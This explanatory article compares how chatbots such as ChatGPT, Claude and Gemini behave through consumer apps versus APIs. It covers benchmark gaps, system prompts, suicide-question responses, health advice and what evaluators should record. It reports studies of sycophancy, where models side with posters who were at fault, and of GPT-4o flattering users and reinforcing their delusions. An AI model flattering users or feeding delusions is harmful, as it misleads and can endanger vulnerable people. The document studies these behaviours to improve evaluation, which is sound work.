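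The researchers used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six cover general ability, and the researchers shortened these from 28,659 questions to 858 because the full set would have taken too long in a chat window. Two others are BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and AA-Omniscience, which tests expert knowledge.

The ninth, AITA, measures sycophancy. It takes disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Each dispute comes in two versions, one in which the forum sided with the poster and one rewritten so that the poster is at fault. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells the poster in both versions that they did nothing wrong.

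The researchers' software opened the chat sites in a browser and typed in the prompts. Once every browser and API session was ready, it submitted the same question to all of them within seconds, so a model update between the two tests could not explain a difference in the answers. It asked each question five times in the browser and five times through the API. The tests ran from March 6 to May 24, 2026, with memory and other personal features off, and the same program scored both sets of answers.

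| Benchmark | Subject | API | Chat app | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exams | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School math | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Finishing a scene sensibly | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | Working out who or what a sentence means | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
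| BBQ | Stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Not siding with both posters | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

Scores were on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app. The gap was 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and largest for GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 4.6. The AITA benchmark accounts for more than a third of the average gap, which falls to about 2.4 points over the other eight benchmarks.

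Individual results vary much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both posters in 27% of disputes through the API and 56% in the app. On WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app. GPT-5.3 Instant did better in the app on BBQ, scoring 93.9% compared with 91.5% through the API.

The systems were also less consistent in the app than through the API. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong. A question answered correctly in four of five runs scores 60%, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs agree. The average score was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app.

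### Does the best model stay the best?

Someone choosing a chatbot may care more about rankings than scores. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings on the two paths with Spearman's correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. On AITA, GPT-5.3 Instant rises from last place through the API to third in the app, while Gemini 3 Flash Fast falls from second to fifth. The squared differences for all seven systems add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/336 = 0.5. The mean over the nine benchmarks was 0.52.

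Some of these changes in ranking are probably noise. On GSM8K, all seven API scores lie between 97.9% and 99.1%, a spread of about three questions out of 237, so two batches of API runs might also rank the systems differently. On AA-Omniscience, where API scores range from 14% to 63%, the two rankings are almost the same. The changes on AITA are harder to attribute to noise, because its API scores span 19 points and the order still changed a good deal.

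The researchers also compare the gap between the API and the app with the difference between two models. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off differed by 4.5 points on average, regardless of which scored higher. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap between the API and the app is about as large, so Wang and colleagues write that switching to the app can hurt performance as much as "downgrading a full model version". That description doesn't quite fit, because the newer model, GPT-5.4 without reasoning, did worse than GPT-5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks.

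### Can an evaluator rebuild the app through the API?

If an app differs from the API only in its system prompt, adding that prompt to API requests should remove the gap. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the seven systems, using prompts that had circulated publicly. They warn that these copies may be incomplete or out of date.

The prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's. For these systems, agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But the prompts did little to close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues report that the mean absolute gap across 45 combinations of system and benchmark went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. A plain average of the 45 gaps they list is about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them.

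The prompts changed some scores a great deal, but often not toward the app's scores. The clearest example is the AITA scores, where a higher score means less sycophancy.

| System | API, no system prompt | API, circulated prompt | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
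| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the circulated system prompt could explain most of the difference between the API and the app. With a circulated prompt, Gemini was much more sycophantic than in the app, and Opus became less sycophantic, although the app made it more so. The oddest result is from GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 88% on HellaSwag with no prompt, 63% with the circulated prompt and 91% in the app. Either ChatGPT was using a different prompt, or something else in the app offset the prompt's effect.

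The method worked best for Gemini 3 Flash Fast. With the prompt, its score on AA-Omniscience fell from 63.1% to 55.5%, near the app's 53.3%, and its WinoGrande score fell from 97.0% to 92.2%, near the app's 92.0%. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, the gap between its API and app scores shrank from about 4.6 points to 2.5. A system prompt may therefore explain much more of the gap for some products than for others. The experiment would be more informative with prompts that the providers had confirmed.

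Wang and colleagues also varied other API settings for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. Accuracy did not change significantly when they varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, or a related setting that limits the choice to the more likely words. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight cases, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where the scores varied by 2.2 points.

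### Why the gap isn't a measure of leakage

The study measures the effect of the access path, not post-cutoff leakage. The researchers turned search off in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's app had no such switch, so they asked Gemini not to search and used the same sentence in the API for a fair comparison. The benchmarks also don't cover recent events. Knowing recent news wouldn't help with school math, for example, and if later facts had helped with any of the questions, the apps should have scored higher.

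To measure leakage, someone could use the same matched procedure to ask the bare API and the app about events after the models' cutoffs, first with the app's search off and then with it on.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the app from the effect of the model inside it. Providers don't generally reveal which version answers in a chat, so the app and the API may have been running different weights. Providers may also send some users' questions to a different model. To check for this, Wang and colleagues ran BBQ from three accounts with each provider and found no statistically significant differences between accounts. But one ChatGPT account scored about three points below the other two, nearly as large as the average gap between app and API.

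The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes the 200 BBQ questions as running in a single session, with earlier questions in the conversation history. The discrepancy probably matters little for BBQ, because a rerun with fresh chats gave nearly the same scores for the two systems tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 83.1% with fresh chats and 84.0% in the main test.

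### Is the app more careful?

Companies can put safety measures in their apps that API requests don't go through, and the apps do handle questions about suicide more carefully than the APIs. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide. They asked each question 100 times in each app and 100 times through each API, collecting 30,000 responses.

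Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. A blinded language model classified each response by whether it answered the question directly. Refusals, referrals to a crisis line and responses with only general safety advice did not count as direct. Overall, 77.4% of API responses were direct, compared with 62.2% in the apps. For very-high-risk questions, the figures were 24.8% for the API and 4.6% for the apps. For high-risk questions, they were 80.1% and 48.4%.

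A direct answer may be appropriate for a low-risk question, but for the riskiest questions the difference clearly favors the apps. Someone who tested only the API would overestimate the danger to people using the apps. Cantor and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake. Many companies build their own products on these APIs, and those products may be unsafe even if ChatGPT's website is safe.

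The evidence on other sensitive subjects is weaker. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the chatbot, using 100 questions and statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and topics such as crime (*Dual Standards*, 2026). Judges then decided which of a model's two responses to each prompt, if either, held back or filtered more.

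| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three rows differ in the same direction, but the human judges found hardly any difference, and a split of 18 to 13 could easily be chance. Claude's judgment of ChatGPT matched the human one in only 14% of cases. A fourth judge, a small model trained to recognize moderated text, rated each response separately. It flagged more of ChatGPT's responses in the app (86%) than through the API (26%), but fewer of Gemini's in the app (78%) than through the API (89%).

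Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently more restrictive, a stronger claim than these results support. Their set-up also differed slightly between the API and the app. Both used the same instruction, which told the model that it was an expert at responding to statements, but it was in the system prompt for the API and at the start of the user's message in the app. Models may give instructions in those two positions different weight.

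### When the direction changes with the model

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a chatbot might feed a user's delusions. Kimi K2, another language model, played a trusting user with signs of mania or an interest in conspiracy theories, and GPT-4o or GPT-5 replied for 20 turns. The researchers used the same 14 opening messages with each model, both through the API and in ChatGPT, which made 56 conversations. For the ChatGPT tests, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

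Two assistants graded every reply. They rated the strength of each instance of harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, from 1 to 3. They did the same for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The table gives the average total per reply.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
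| Helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in ChatGPT than through the API. GPT-5 did slightly worse in ChatGPT, although with 14 conversations per condition, the difference in harmful behavior could well be due to chance. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also looks greater through the API, where harmful behavior fell by a factor of about 6.5, than in ChatGPT, where it fell by a factor of about 3.3.

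The difference between the API and ChatGPT also depends on the length of the conversation. Early on, GPT-4o's API replies did much worse than ChatGPT's on delusion reinforcement and escalation, but after about 15 turns the two looked alike. A test of only a few turns would have overstated the difference over a long conversation.

In a study of health advice, differences between ChatGPT and the API reversed between two model versions released close together. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through ChatGPT and through the API with an empty system prompt. With GPT-5.3, 76% of ChatGPT's responses asked the patient for more information, compared with 54% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% for ChatGPT and 77% for the API. ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3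 but harder to read with GPT-5.4. Using the gap measured for GPT-5.3 to correct API results for GPT-5.4 would therefore have made them worse.

The medical content differed less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each response added to the question, then calculated the overlap between two lists A and B as

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in both lists together. For GPT-5.3, two responses from the same path had an average overlap of 0.65, and two from different paths 0.62. The levels of care that responses mentioned, from looking after oneself to calling 911, showed no significant difference between paths. For a study of whether ChatGPT gives sound medical advice, this is somewhat reassuring about API tests. For a study of how patients react to that advice, tone and readability may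 matter as much as content.

### Different paths, different web pages

Pu and colleagues left web search on for GPT-5.4, so their study is the most relevant to retrieval. Two responses to the same question shared only about 17% of the web pages they cited when they came from the same path, and 11% when they came from different paths. For whole websites, the overlap was 39% within a path and 30% between paths.

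Whether someone uses the app or the API affects which sources a response cites, but so does chance. If only some pages about a subject mention a later event, the model may retrieve one of them in the app but not through the API, or in one run but not the next. One test with search on therefore can't establish that a product reliably returns information about the event.

Pu and colleagues also cite a study of news by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues (2025), which found that ChatGPT and the API selected different sources and differed in how diverse those sources were. Both results concern the sources in the answers, and neither study measured whether the differences led to answers with more facts from after a cutoff.

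### A provider's own comparison

Outside researchers have to guess what an app adds, but a provider knows both the weights and the prompt when it compares its app with its API. Anthropic made this comparison in its test of political even-handedness. On Claude.ai, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view more often than its predecessor did, but through the API it did so less often.

This is better evidence of a prompt's effect than Wang and colleagues could get from circulated copies, because Anthropic can attribute the change to an instruction it wrote. However, Anthropic tested its own products with its own grader. Evaluators also can't assume the gap is the same size for other behavior, since Anthropic's election test found almost no gap.

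### Which test supports which claim?

The API's main advantage is control. An evaluator can write the system prompt, leave out tools and often choose a dated version of the model, which another team can use later to repeat the test. Providers sometimes add hidden instructions, so the evaluator may still not be testing the model alone, but this control rules out many possible explanations for a result.

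An API also makes larger tests practical because it could run them much faster than the apps. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours in the apps and waited two hours after hitting a limit. Their five runs took 7,290 prompts for one system, which is about six days of continuous work if the limit applied to each system separately.

Testing in an app can be hard to automate. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their prompts by hand because the sites blocked their software. One of the apps that Wang and colleagues tested turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so their software had to type the text instead. A provider's terms of service may also forbid automated use, even for research.

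The argument for testing in the app is that users get the whole product there, including the provider's prompt, filters and routing, and often memory and search. Some features have no counterpart in the API, so an evaluator can't discover their limits through it. ChatGPT Health, for example, is a mode of ChatGPT that can use a person's medical records. When Pu and colleagues selected it for their 50 questions, it activated for only 42, because the other eight were about someone else's health.

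The better path depends on the claim, especially on whether "default behaviour" means the model's trained tendencies or the product as shipped.

| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model this tendency | API with an empty system prompt and checks for hidden text, or an open-weight model |
| People who use the app encounter this behavior | The app, with the plan and settings those people have |
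| Products built on the model will behave this way | API with those products' own prompts and tools |
| The model could have forecast this event | API with no search or with search results saved in advance, and an event from after the model's training |
| The newer version behaves better | Both versions on the same path, for a claim about that path only |

An evaluator who wants to describe an app but can't afford a full test there can combine the two. The evaluator runs all the questions through the API, repeats a random selection in the app, and calculates

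estimate for the app = API average on all questions + average of (app − API) on the repeated questions

Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 conversations through the API and the model is sycophantic in 30% of them. The evaluator then repeats 200 of them in the app and finds a rate 10 points higher than for the same 200 through the API, so the estimate for the app is 40%. This takes a tenth of the work of repeating all 2,000 in the app. But the correction is valid only for that model, that set of questions and roughly that period, and 200 conversations may be too few if the app's answers vary a lot.

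### What to record

A reader can judge what a test of default behaviour shows only if the report describes what the model received. Six items are enough for most tests:

- **Access path.** The report should name the app or API, and any reseller in between. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, reached OpenAI's models through OpenRouter. For an app, the subscription plan and memory settings belong here too.
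- **Model version.** This is the exact identifier used in the request, or the name shown in the app. A name ending in "latest" can refer to different models at different times.
- **Date.** The first and last day of testing are both useful, since a provider can change a prompt or a model in between. The time zone matters if the questions depend on the current day.
- **Full prompt.** This includes the system prompt, even if it was empty, and shows which text was in the system prompt and which in the user's message.
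- **Search setting.** Search may have been on, off or merely discouraged by an instruction, as with Gemini. If it was on, the report should record whether the model actually searched and which pages it read.
- **Instructions known to be added.** These include a published app prompt, with its date, or a current date that the provider inserts. "None known" is more accurate than "none", unless the evaluator could read the model's entire input.

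The results for GPT-5 show why the date belongs on the list. Kirgis and colleagues based their study on SpiralBench, an existing benchmark whose developer had tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025. They repeated the test in early October with the same 14 opening messages and the same model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. Its grades showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, but more helpful than harmful behavior in October.

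OpenAI says that name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so the company had probably changed the model, although a change in the surrounding text could also explain the difference. If the August report had left out only the date, someone reading it in October would conclude that GPT-5 usually encouraged delusions, and might think that Kirgis and colleagues had made a mistake when they found the opposite. With both dates, the reader can see that the results are compatible because the system behind the name changed within two months.
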